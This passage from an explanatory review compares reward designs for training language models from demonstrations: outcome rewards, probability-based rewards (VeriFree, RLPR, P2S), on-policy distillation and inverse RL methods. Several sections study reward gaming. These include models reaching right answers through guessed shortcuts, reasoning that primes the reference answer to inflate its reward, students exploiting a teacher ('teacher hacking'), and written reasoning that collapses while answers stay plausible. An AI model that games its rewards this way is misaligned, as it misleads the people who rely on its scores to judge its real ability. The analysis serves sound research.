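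Form may also partly explain why outcome rewards worked better after SRL than before it. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on school maths solutions with different amounts and kinds of error, then trained it with an outcome reward. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. As the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%, average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. After training with the outcome reward, it was about 60% in every case.

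The researchers also tried SFT on just eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Training with the outcome reward then brought the model to 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after SFT on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% with no SFT. Eight examples with true sums led to only 60.9%. False sums are very unlikely to teach the model better than true ones, so the results probably vary a lot between runs. But with larger sets of examples, the short format did better than the full solutions whether the sums were true or not.

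Much of the gain over the model without SFT came from formatting, because the test accepted answers only in a fixed layout. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, that model reached 80.1%, and the other models' lead shrank to less than ten points. Misra and colleagues also scored only the answers, so "restores reasoning" in their title means that accuracy recovered.

SRL's penalty for malformed replies could have prepared its model for outcome rewards in the same way. SWE-RL's exact-match run gives a rough idea of how much format contributes there, but SRL has no such comparison.

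Scores based on answers can also hide a loss of reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2026) studied four reasoning models after SFT on ordinary questions and answers. The models kept giving plausible answers while their written reasoning became empty or incomplete, or disappeared.

### Right answers by wrong methods

Outcome rewards have the same weakness, since a right answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that replace the essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or checking a remembered answer against a few of the conditions. They didn't count a method as a shortcut merely because it differed from the reference solution. In one solution, the model wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer.

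Eleven models attempted mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Three language models then judged the solutions by majority vote. They flagged 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to the exam questions, compared with 2.2% on easy textbook problems. These shares include solutions with wrong answers. Among right answers alone, GPT-4.1 had the largest share of shortcuts, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the smallest, at 8.2%.

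The judges agreed with human experts on about 75% of 300 solutions. They missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their shortcut rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. The rate for a model that rarely takes shortcuts may not be a lower bound, because the judges have far more chances to raise false alarms than to miss shortcuts.

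Some of the flagged methods are also sound. In the paper's main example, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to it. The model estimated the size of the primes, tested numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The problem may have been meant to test a different skill, but a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is correct and an outcome reward should accept it.

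The clearest evidence of a problem comes from a test in which researchers told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of problems solved correctly without shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts that the models couldn't replace with a proper derivation.

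An outcome reward would have given each of those shortcuts full marks. A reward for matching an expert's steps would probably have penalized some of them, because a guess is less likely to reproduce the expert's next line than to hit a short final answer. But it would also have penalized sound derivations that differed from the expert's, which an outcome reward accepts.

Ren and colleagues measured finished models, so their figures don't show how outcome rewards affect reasoning during training. Valmeekam and colleagues tracked this by training their maze models further with GRPO and a reward for correct paths. The model that had learned from correct logs of cave-like mazes went from solving 56.2% of them to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. It therefore solved about 46% of the mazes with valid reasoning before this training and about 39%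 after it. In the model for mazes without loops, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of correct paths with a valid log rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. Because accuracy rose in both models, it couldn't be used to identify the one whose reasoning was getting worse.

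## Is a model's probability a better yardstick than text overlap?

Text overlap compares the wording of two strings. A language model can instead give the probability of a string in a given context, which depends on the context's meaning as well as its wording. Researchers turn this probability into a reward in two ways that are easy to confuse. With a reference-probability reward, the policy writes its own reasoning, and the reward is the probability of the expert's answer given that reasoning. On-policy distillation scores the policy's own response by the probability a teacher model gives each token.

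### The probability of the expert's answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, wanted to train models on questions from fields such as law and chemistry, where a simple rule often can't check an answer. In their method, VeriFree, the policy writes reasoning $z$ for a question $x$. The system then puts the reference answer $y^*$ where the policy's own answer would have gone, and the reward is the probability that the policy gives to it:

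$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t}).$$

This takes one extra pass through the policy and needs no second model.

Suppose the reference answer is 6. The policy might give "6" a probability of 0.8 after sound reasoning, but only 0.02 after reasoning that ends with "a total of 7 apples". VeriFree uses these probabilities as the rewards. An outcome reward would instead score a sampled answer, so the reward after the sound reasoning would be 1 in 80% of samples and 0 in the rest, which also averages 0.8. So if only one string counts as correct, VeriFree's expected reward equals that of an exact-match check. VeriFree avoids the randomness of sampling an answer, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the resulting training signal is never higher.

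The equivalence means that VeriFree shares the faults of exact matching. If the reference is "8/5" and the reasoning leads the policy to write "1.6", the reward is low even though the answer is right. The researchers added equivalent answers to a set of maths problems, which improved the results slightly. Bad reasoning also scores well if it makes the right answer likely, as it would with an outcome reward.

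VeriFree helps little on problems the policy almost never solves. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the policy learns nothing if it gives the reference answer a probability close to zero. Unlike GRPO, VeriFree doesn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards, so rewards of 0.0001 and 0.0002 barely change the policy.

### Averaging over the answer's tokens

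A product of probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, and one unlikely token can make it very small. VeriFree's training data therefore included only answers of fewer than seven tokens. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit by taking the mean of the token probabilities. In its example, the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55.

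In their experiments, the model trained with the mean scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems. The model trained with sequence likelihood, which is based on the product, scored 33.5%, below the 41.4% it had scored before training.

However, a mean gives the decisive token no more weight than the tokens around it. Suppose the expert's action in the browser example, `click(18)`, is split into the tokens `click`, `(`, `18` and `)`. If the model's reasoning wrongly leads it to element 19, these tokens might have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.99. If its reasoning correctly leads it to press Enter, they might have probabilities of 0.02, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99. The means are about 0.75 and 0.65, so the wrong decision scores higher, just as it does with text overlap. The products are nearly equal, at 0.010 and 0.012. Neither formula rewards pressing Enter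 as a valid alternative. These probabilities are invented, and both methods were designed for answering questions.

RLPR also subtracts a baseline $r'$, the score of the reference answer when the policy answers without any reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r = \operatorname{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1).$$

The baseline $r'$ is meant to limit the reward to what the reasoning adds. But $r'$ is the same for every attempt at a question, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. With GRPO, the baseline can therefore matter only through the clipping, which gives 0 to every attempt whose reasoning made the reference answer less likely. Removing this step lowered the scores on two benchmarks by 2.7 and 2.4 points.

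### Comparisons with outcome rewards

To test the reward itself, Yu and colleagues had people mark eight responses to each of 50 general questions and 50 maths problems. They calculated AUC, the chance that a right response scores above a wrong one to the same question. On the general questions, a rule-based checker reached only 0.61, mainly because it rejected right answers in unfamiliar wording, and a model trained to check answers reached 0.69. The mean probability reached about 0.90, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, so it still put about one pair in ten in the wrong order. On the maths problems, the rule-based checker already reached 0.95, which left little room for improvement.

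The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. The table shows average scores on four general benchmarks and on those four plus three maths benchmarks.

| Training | General (%) | All seven (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Outcome reward, checked by rules | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| Outcome reward, checked by a model | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RLPR | 56.1 | 53.6 |

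RLPR beat the rule-based reward by 1.0 point over all seven benchmarks, and by 3.8 points with a Llama model, but the rules were poor at checking these answers. On maths data, where the rules work well, adding the probability reward to the rule-based reward raised the TheoremQA score from 44.8% to 48.8% and lowered the Minerva score from 50.0% to 49.0%.

VeriFree did better in its own paper, where it roughly matched or slightly beat a model-checked reward. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with the checker, while the smallest model scored 46.9% and 47.0%, respectively. The two papers used different base models and evaluated answers with different checkers. *Checking the Checkers* warns that different graders can give the same method different scores. It also notes that probability rewards still give too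 little credit to correct paraphrases.

### The probability of the remaining steps

VeriFree and RLPR score only the reference answer. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) also scores the steps leading to it. The method needs a complete reference solution, which the policy writes itself, without an expert. The policy is given the question and its answer and writes several candidate solutions. The system keeps the one after which the policy assigns the answer the highest probability.

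It then cuts each ordinary attempt into equal-sized pieces, which it treats as steps. Let $p_i$ be the first $i$ pieces of the attempt, and $s_t$ the part of the reference solution from step $t$ onwards. The Path Faithfulness Reward for piece $i$ is

$$r_i = \max_t \left[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\right],$$

where $q$ is the question and $p_{\text{masked}}$ is the same opening with its content hidden. If the opening raises the probability of the rest of the reference from 0.01 to 0.04, the reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The last piece gets the log-probability of the answer instead, and later pieces count for more in the weighted average. P2S uses this score only when every attempt in the group has failed. In one example with two failed attempts, a step that examined the wrong dates scored 0.12 and a step that identified the right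 entities scored 0.87.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on open-ended medical questions and on DROP, a dataset whose questions about a passage require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The scores below are averages from three model judges.

| Training | DROP (%) | Medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 21.8 |
| SFT, then word overlap with the reference answer | 68.4 | 22.4 |
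| SFT, then an outcome reward checked by a model | 66.5 | 21.3 |
| SFT, then VeriFree | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| SFT, then RLPR | 67.6 | 22.9 |
| SFT, then P2S | 70.7 | 24.3 |

In this fairly direct comparison of probability with text overlap, neither was clearly better. Word overlap scored 0.8 points higher than RLPR on DROP and 0.5 points lower on the medical questions. The answers had at most 50 characters, which left little room for the paraphrases that overlap handles badly. P2S scored highest on both tests, although one of the three judges rated it below the untrained model on the medical questions (25.9% against 27.0%).

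The path reward depended heavily on the reference solution. When the researchers picked the reference at random from the candidates, the DROP score fell to 66.2%, below the 68.4% the model reached without a path reward. The method also takes more computation, because the system has to generate the candidates and compare each opening with many possible continuations.

### Credit for priming the answer

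A model is more likely to write a number or phrase that has already appeared in its context. Reasoning can therefore raise the probability of the expert's answer just by mentioning it. If the expert's answer is 14, an attempt that ends with "so it is 12, 14, 16 or 18" might give 14 a probability of 0.25 without deriving it.

With VeriFree, this guess earns no more than it would from an exact-match check, because the policy would also answer 14 a quarter of the time. The policy never sees the reference while reasoning, so it can't copy it. RLPR is easier to game because it averages over tokens. An attempt can get a higher reward by using phrases likely to appear in the reference, even if it gets the key fact wrong.

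P2S can give this kind of credit in two other ways. First, its reference solutions come from a policy that has seen the answer, and the selection rule favours any solution that makes the answer probable, including one that just states it. Second, an attempt can gain by guessing the answer early, because the reward uses whichever remaining part of the reference benefits most, which may be a last line that repeats the answer. Subtracting the score for the masked opening doesn't prevent this, because the mask hides the guess and so its benefit isn't subtracted. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that solutions written with the answer in view may be flawed or trivial, but they don't test how often their selection rule keeps such solutions.

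RLPR can also reinforce a wrong answer. It replaces the policy's answer with the reference for scoring, but trains the policy on the whole original response. If good reasoning makes the reference answer, 14, likely but the policy happens to write 41, training makes 41 more likely too. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) accounts for the policy's own answer by measuring how probable the reference becomes after it.

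### A teacher that scores the student's tokens

On-policy distillation needs no reference answer. The policy, now called the student, writes a response $y$, and a teacher model reads it. At each position $t$, with $c_t$ standing for the prompt and the response so far, the student's token earns

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t).$$

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is $\log 0.2$, or −1.61. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is +0.47. Every token gets a score, even when the whole attempt fails. The teacher scores tokens in the states that the student reaches, which addresses the exposure bias of SFT.

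Because token probabilities multiply, the rewards over a whole response add up to $\log p_T(y) - \log p_S(y)$, where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities of the complete response. Averaging over the responses that the student writes gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] = \sum_y p_S(y) \log \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)} = -\text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T).$$

Maximising the expected reward therefore minimises the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, known as reverse KL. It has the same form as the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point. The student's probability appears inside the reward and changes during training, but its contribution to the gradient averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1. An implementation can therefore treat each reward as a fixed number.

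Reverse KL penalises the student for taking actions that are unlikely under the teacher, while forward KL, $\text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$, penalises it for giving too little probability to actions that are likely under the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives probabilities of 0.495 to `click(18)`, 0.495 to `press(Enter)` and 0.01 to `click(19)`, and a limited student can only either press Enter every time or choose evenly among all three. Reverse KL is 0.70 for the student that always presses Enter and 0.91 for the one that chooses evenly, so minimising it selects the first, which never makes the wrong click, `click(19)`. Forward KL is infinite for the student that always presses Enter, because that student never clicks 18, and 0.36 for the one that chooses evenly. A student that could copy the teacher exactly would score 0 on both.

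This example also shows an advantage over matching a single demonstration. The teacher gives the valid alternative as much credit as the demonstrated click if it has learned that both actions work.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, distinguish the objective above from a common simplification that credits each token only with its own $r_t$ and ignores how an early choice affects the scores of later tokens. They also describe a constructed case in which a step that reduces reverse KL to the teacher lowers the student's task reward, even though the teacher earns more task reward than the student.

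### Teachers that prefer wrong answers

In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how often a teacher's scores favour a wrong attempt. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from each student, then compared the responses that reached a right final answer with those that reached a wrong one. The table shows the share of prompts on which the wrong response had the lower reverse KL and so would have earned the higher total reward. Like MMLU-Pro, superGPQA tests knowledge across many subjects.

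| Student and teacher | Hard maths (%) | Common sense (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | superGPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B teacher | 27.0 | 39.2 | 27.8 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 27B teacher | 26.4 | 38.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B teacher | 39.0 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 32B teacher | 37.9 | 31.9 | 50.4 | 65.6 |

On superGPQA, the Qwen teachers favoured the wrong response more than half the time, and the largest teacher did worse than the smallest. In most other cases, the teacher favoured the wrong response less than half the time, but still in a large minority of comparisons.

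The score behind these figures depends on the student's probabilities as well as the teacher's, and it adds up over tokens, so length can affect it. The figures therefore don't show exactly which response was more probable under the teacher. On-policy distillation nevertheless optimises this quantity when it scores whole responses.

A teacher model can assign a mistake low probability and still give the whole response a positive total reward. Suppose a student model writes `x = 12 - 5 = 8`, giving the 8 a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives it 0.01. The reward for that token is ln(0.01/0.3) ≈ −3.4. If the student then continues sensibly from the wrong value, the teacher may find the later tokens likely, because it is conditioned on the same context. If the next hundred tokens each receive +0.04, they add up to +4, which outweighs the penalty for the mistake.

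Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, found that about 68% of all response tokens were in failed maths attempts at points where the 8-billion-parameter student and 32-billion-parameter teacher largely agreed. Much of this agreement may be harmless, since most tokens in a failed solution aren't mistakes. But it means the disagreement at each token, even combined with the final result, doesn't show where the attempt went wrong.

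The amount of disagreement also poorly predicts whether an attempt failed. *DiffGate* (2026) found almost the same average disagreement on right and wrong maths solutions. On code, wrong solutions had somewhat more, but disagreement distinguished them from right ones with an AUC of only 0.60. The largest disagreements often fell on ordinary words or variable names.

A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable of the teachers tested failed to improve a 1.7-billion-parameter student. To explain this, the paper measures whether a teacher gives higher probabilities to tokens in the student's correct attempts than in its incorrect ones, and reports that this predicted how training would go. Song and Zheng describe a related problem in mathematics, where a teacher continuing a student's solution reaches the right answer less often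 as the student's part gets longer. A teacher's accuracy on its own solutions can therefore overstate how well it judges a student's.

### Teacher hacking

If a teacher only approximates the behaviour that researchers want, a student might get closer to the teacher while getting further from the goal. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, call this teacher hacking. It is hard to measure with real experts because nobody can calculate the probability that an expert would write a given response, so the researchers used a third model, the oracle, to stand in for the expert.

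The oracle had 3 billion parameters, the teacher 800 million and the student 250 million. In the summarisation experiment, the teacher and student both began with SFT on the oracle's responses to 25,000 prompts. The student then trained to match the teacher's token probabilities in 50 passes over 200,000 prompts. On separate test prompts, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher (the proxy) and from the oracle (the true goal), both as KL divergences.

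When the student trained on a fixed set of teacher responses, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The rise was modest, since the distance from the oracle was around 19 and varied by about one unit. Tiapkin and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would also stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

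The U-shape disappeared when either the teacher or the student wrote new responses for every pass. Fresh data also brought the student closer to the teacher than the fixed set did. So the damage seems to come from repeating the same responses, since getting closer to this teacher wasn't harmful in itself. The result looks more like subtle overfitting than a student learning to exploit its teacher's errors. The experiment also measures distance from another model, not the number of wrong answers.

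Three cheaper changes reduced the problem with fixed data:

- Stopping after one to three passes avoided the rise.
- With the same total number of responses, using more prompts and fewer responses per prompt kept the student closer to the oracle.
- Generating two or three responses for every prompt, instead of one, improved both distances.

The curves also suggest a way to detect hacking without an oracle. On a log-log plot, the distance from the teacher followed a straight line with fresh data, but with fixed data it deviated from that line when hacking began.

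### What the remedies cost

Generating fresh responses during training requires more computation. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments with Qwen models, on-policy distillation took 196.8 GPU-hours, while training on stored teacher responses took 12.2 GPU-hours, plus about 50 to generate them. A compromise is to sample the student's responses once, then store and reuse them with the teacher's probabilities. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) notes that this makes the quality of the teacher's scores more important, because the student learns from the same scores repeatedly.

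Zhan and colleagues instead adjusted the teacher before distillation. They trained it with rewards for right answers and for staying close to a smaller model, plus a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. This took another 141.5 GPU-hours, though one adjusted teacher can serve many students. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher then favoured wrong responses on 36.6% of MMLU-Pro prompts, down from 47.6%. On the easier of two maths tests, its student scored 61.5%, compared with 50.2% after ordinary on-policy distillation. The adjusted teacher also became better at the tasks, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

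The researchers also did the reverse, rewarding a teacher for moving away from the smaller model. This teacher scored 65.1% on the same maths test, above the original teacher's 62.5%, but distillation cut its student's score from 52.6% to 21.5%. A teacher can thus give right answers while its probabilities make a student much worse. A stronger preference for wrong responses can't fully explain the drop, because the student also got worse on MMLU-Pro, where its score fell from 29.7% to 12.3%. There, this teacher favoured wrong responses on 47.2% of prompts, about as often as the original did.

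Other remedies use correctness to decide when to apply the teacher's guidance. Song and Zheng describe TGOPD, which first has the teacher attempt each problem, then uses the results to choose between distillation and an outcome reward. Too strict a threshold made performance worse, presumably because it left the student with too little guidance. *DiffGate* applies the teacher's scores only to attempts that have failed a check, so the scores can't penalize a right answer for being unusual. Both methods need a way to check answers, which researchers often lack when they turn to rewards from demonstrations.

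## Can the reward be learned from the demonstrations instead?

Researchers chose the formula for each reward described so far, whether it compares words, action fields or probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward from the demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of finding the reward an expert was maximising, given the expert's behaviour and assuming it is optimal.

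A learned reward could score situations that no expert recorded, and it might give a high score to a good action that nobody demonstrated. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a reward is often a much shorter description of a task than the behaviour is, and that researchers prefer to use a reward when an agent has to outperform the people it learns from.

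### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Let $J(\pi, r)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under reward function $r$, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, give the classical objective as

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r).$$

For each candidate reward, the inner step finds the policy that earns the most. The outer step then picks the reward under which the expert comes closest to earning as much as that policy. The expert can never earn more, because the policy could always copy the expert.

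A reward of zero everywhere already reaches this maximum. Every policy then earns the same reward, so the expert is optimal, but so is an agent that clicks at random. Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the rewards that fit. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) summarise the usual approach: prefer the reward that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the alternatives, cap its size, and penalise large values. This rules out the constant reward, but the researcher chooses these criteria rather than learning them from the data.

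The choice of reward may not matter if the only aim is to perform as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under that reward, even if it never recovers the reward itself. But a reward that is good enough for this can still score other actions wrongly. For example, a policy that learns to earn a reward for exact matches every time will behave like the expert, but the same reward gives no credit for pressing Enter when that is valid and the expert did something else.

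### A critic that tries to spot the expert

Two methods adapted IRL to neural networks: Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, and Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published in 2018. Both train a critic to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and the policy earns reward when the critic mistakes its actions for the expert's. Let $D(s,a)$ be the critic's estimate of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the expert. Leaving out a term that keeps the policy varied, the objective is

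$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))].$$

Suppose that in the browser example, experts click the button half the time and press Enter the other half. The policy does each of these 20% of the time and makes the wrong click, `click(19)`, 60% of the time. One round of training then has three steps:

1. The policy acts, and the system collects its actions alongside the experts'.
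2. The critic trains on both sets. Its best estimate for each valid action is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71, and its best estimate for the wrong click is 0.
3. The policy trains with these estimates as rewards, which makes both valid actions more likely and the wrong click less likely.

If the policy now takes each valid action 40% of the time, the best estimate for those actions falls to 0.56, so the critic has to train again before the next round. The process ends when the policy behaves like the experts and the critic's best estimate is 0.5.

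Pressing Enter gets full credit here because some experts did it. If none had, the ideal critic would give it 0, the same score it gives the wrong click.

A critic that gives 0.5 to everything is useless as a judge once training ends. AIRL gets around this by building a separate reward $f$ into the critic:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

When $D$ is 0.5, $\exp f$ equals the policy's probability for the action, which by then equals the expert's. So $f$ is then the log-probability that the expert would take the action. Like a teacher's token probabilities, it measures how typical the action is of the expert, not whether the action works.

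### Scoring written reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts this approach to language models in a method called R-AIRL. Its critic estimates, at each token of a solution, the probability that the reasoning so far is good. The token's reward is the log-odds of that probability.

The critic learns more than how to tell the expert's solutions from the policy's. Its positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the policy's solutions that reach the same answer as the expert. Its negative examples are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions in which the researchers changed a number or an arithmetic sign. For questions outside school maths, a language model wrote plausible reasoning that led to a wrong option.

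The researchers compared a critic that scores only the last token with critics that score every fifteenth token or every token. In each case, GRPO uses the average score over the whole solution, so the policy never gets separate credit for individual steps.

The table shows test accuracy on GSM8K (school maths with human solutions), MMLU-Pro and MedReason (medical exam questions). Language models wrote the demonstrations for the last two.

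| Dataset and model | SFT (%) | Last token (%) | Every 15th (%) | Every token (%) | Outcome reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
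| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

Scoring the last token beat SFT in seven of the nine rows. The gains were about 14 to 16 points on GSM8K but less than 2 elsewhere, which is within the margin of error. The table doesn't include the models before training, so some of the GSM8K gap may come from SFT making them worse, as it did in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

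The outcome reward did better than every learned reward in every row. R-AIRL labels the policy's solutions by comparing their answers with the expert's, which is already an outcome check when the expert's answer is right. On these datasets, training the policy directly on that check worked better than first training a critic on it.

The critic is useful because it can judge solutions to new questions for which nobody has an answer. Fanconi and colleagues tested this by sampling 16 solutions per question and keeping the one with the highest average score. Accuracy rose in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and critic, typically by two or three points. The worst policy on GSM8K gained the most, rising from 38.4% to 55.7%, but remained below SFT. For the Qwen2.5 and Llama models, a right solution outscored a wrong one 60% to 86% of the time. With many samples, a majority vote over the answers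 became competitive with picking the top-scored solution, and a vote weighted by the critic's scores did best overall.

They also tested whether the critic could find a mistake by planting one error in a correct GSM8K solution and looking for the largest drop in reward. With the Llama critic that scores every token, the drop was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The headline figure of 86.1% is for blocks of fifteen tokens, where chance gives 56%. However, the planted errors were changed numbers and swapped operators, the same kinds of error the critic had trained on. For mistakes that models make themselves, the paper gives individual examples but no success rate.

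### Comparing two answers

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) started with questions and expert answers that included no reasoning. In their method, RARO, the policy reasons and then answers. A critic sees the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, but not the policy's reasoning. The critic also reasons, then picks one of the two answers or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both policy and critic.

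On maths tasks, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. The policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 if the critic declares a tie. A blind guess gets the critic only 0.5 on average, so it does better to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's.

In the puzzle Countdown, the task is to combine four given numbers into an expression equal to 24. One published example uses 20, 45, 10 and 23. The critic compares two answers, calculating that (45 − 23) + (20/10) equals 24 and the other equals 87, and picks the first. If that is the expert's answer, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. The policy makes 16 attempts per question, and a single GRPO update then trains the shared model on both roles.

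These rewards can rank a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose the critic rates 15 right answers as ties with the expert's, for a reward of 0.6 each, and mistakes one wrong answer for the expert's, for a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.625. RARO doesn't divide by the spread, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.375 and each right one gets −0.025. The method therefore depends on the critic learning to recognize such wrong answers. To help, half of the critic's training comparisons come from a replay buffer, a store of all the policy's past answers.

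The table shows accuracy on DeepMath, a set of varied maths problems, and how often GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to a published human one.

| Training | 1.5B maths (%) | 3B maths (%) | 7B maths (%) | 7B poetry wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Probability of the expert's answer | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
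| RARO | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RARO, critic picks from 16 attempts | 53.6 | 57.9 | 68.4 | 25.0 |
| Outcome reward | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | – |

RARO achieved 55% to 60% of the outcome reward's gain in maths at each model size. It came closer on Countdown, where checking an answer takes only arithmetic. There, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for the outcome reward, 40.7% for SFT and 2.0% before training. RARO took more training steps, and each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath.

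As with R-AIRL, part of the maths result could come from checking answers against a reference. The critic should declare a tie when the policy's answer is the same as the expert's, and usually favour the expert's when they differ. But the critic can also judge without a reference. In the fifth row, it ran a knockout tournament among the policy's own answers, with four votes per match, and raised accuracy by about 10 to 12 points. The outcome-trained 7B model also improved with 16 attempts, to 76.9%.

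In poetry, training with the critic's rewards greatly improved the poems, as judged by GPT-5, but using the critic to choose among finished poems in the same tournament left the 7B model's win rate unchanged.

### Writing the reward as code

Sapora and colleagues' method, GRACE, learns a reward in the form of Python code that people can read. A language model looks at demonstrations and writes functions that should give expert states high scores and other states low ones. An evolutionary search keeps the functions that best separate the two groups, as measured by AIRL's objective, and shows the language model the states these functions score wrongly so that it can revise the code. An agent then trains on the best function. If necessary, the states the agent reaches become new negative examples for another round.

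GRACE works with few demonstrations. On BabyAI, a set of small grid-world tasks, it used eight expert runs per task, while GAIL used 2,000. A single agent trained on many tasks succeeded 92% of the time with GRACE's reward, 31% with GAIL's and 95% with the true reward. On four simulated robots, GRACE roughly matched or beat GAIL and AIRL on three, but did worse on the humanoid, which has the most complex state. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three tasks in Android's clock app.

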